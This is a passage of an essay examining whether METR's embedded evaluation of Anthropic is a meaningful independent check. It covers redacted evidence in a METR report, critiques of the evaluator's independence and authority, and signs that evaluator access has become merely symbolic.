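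Even with access, METR has not always been able to show the public what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader category than those it had announced for the embedded team three weeks earlier. The paper discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list much of what was missing. But it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust that METR chose the right one.

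### Could access become a symbol?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, is a weak check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

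METR's critical October review is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic does. But Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares it. Those examiners work for a government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat who hoped to be rehired, even if the company doesn't pay the evaluator.

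Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, stressed the need for skilled evaluators and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

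The clearest sign that access has become symbolic would be that a company keeps its evaluators for years without ever changing a decision because of them. A single release that goes ahead unchanged proves little, since the model may have been safe. It would be more worrying if evaluators repeatedly reported the same weakness and the company neither fixed it nor explained why. Other warning signs would be a growing share of redactions, refusing requests for evidence, or replacing a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. Good signs would include a delayed release, a new safeguard tested by the evaluators themselves, or a contract renewed after a harsh report.

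If a scorecard gives a point for having embedded evaluators, a company can earn it even if it gives them little access and ignores what they find. The point would be harder to earn on paper if scorers asked the evaluators, rather than the company, which requests the company refused, how long it delayed their reports, and which problems it fixed after they found them.
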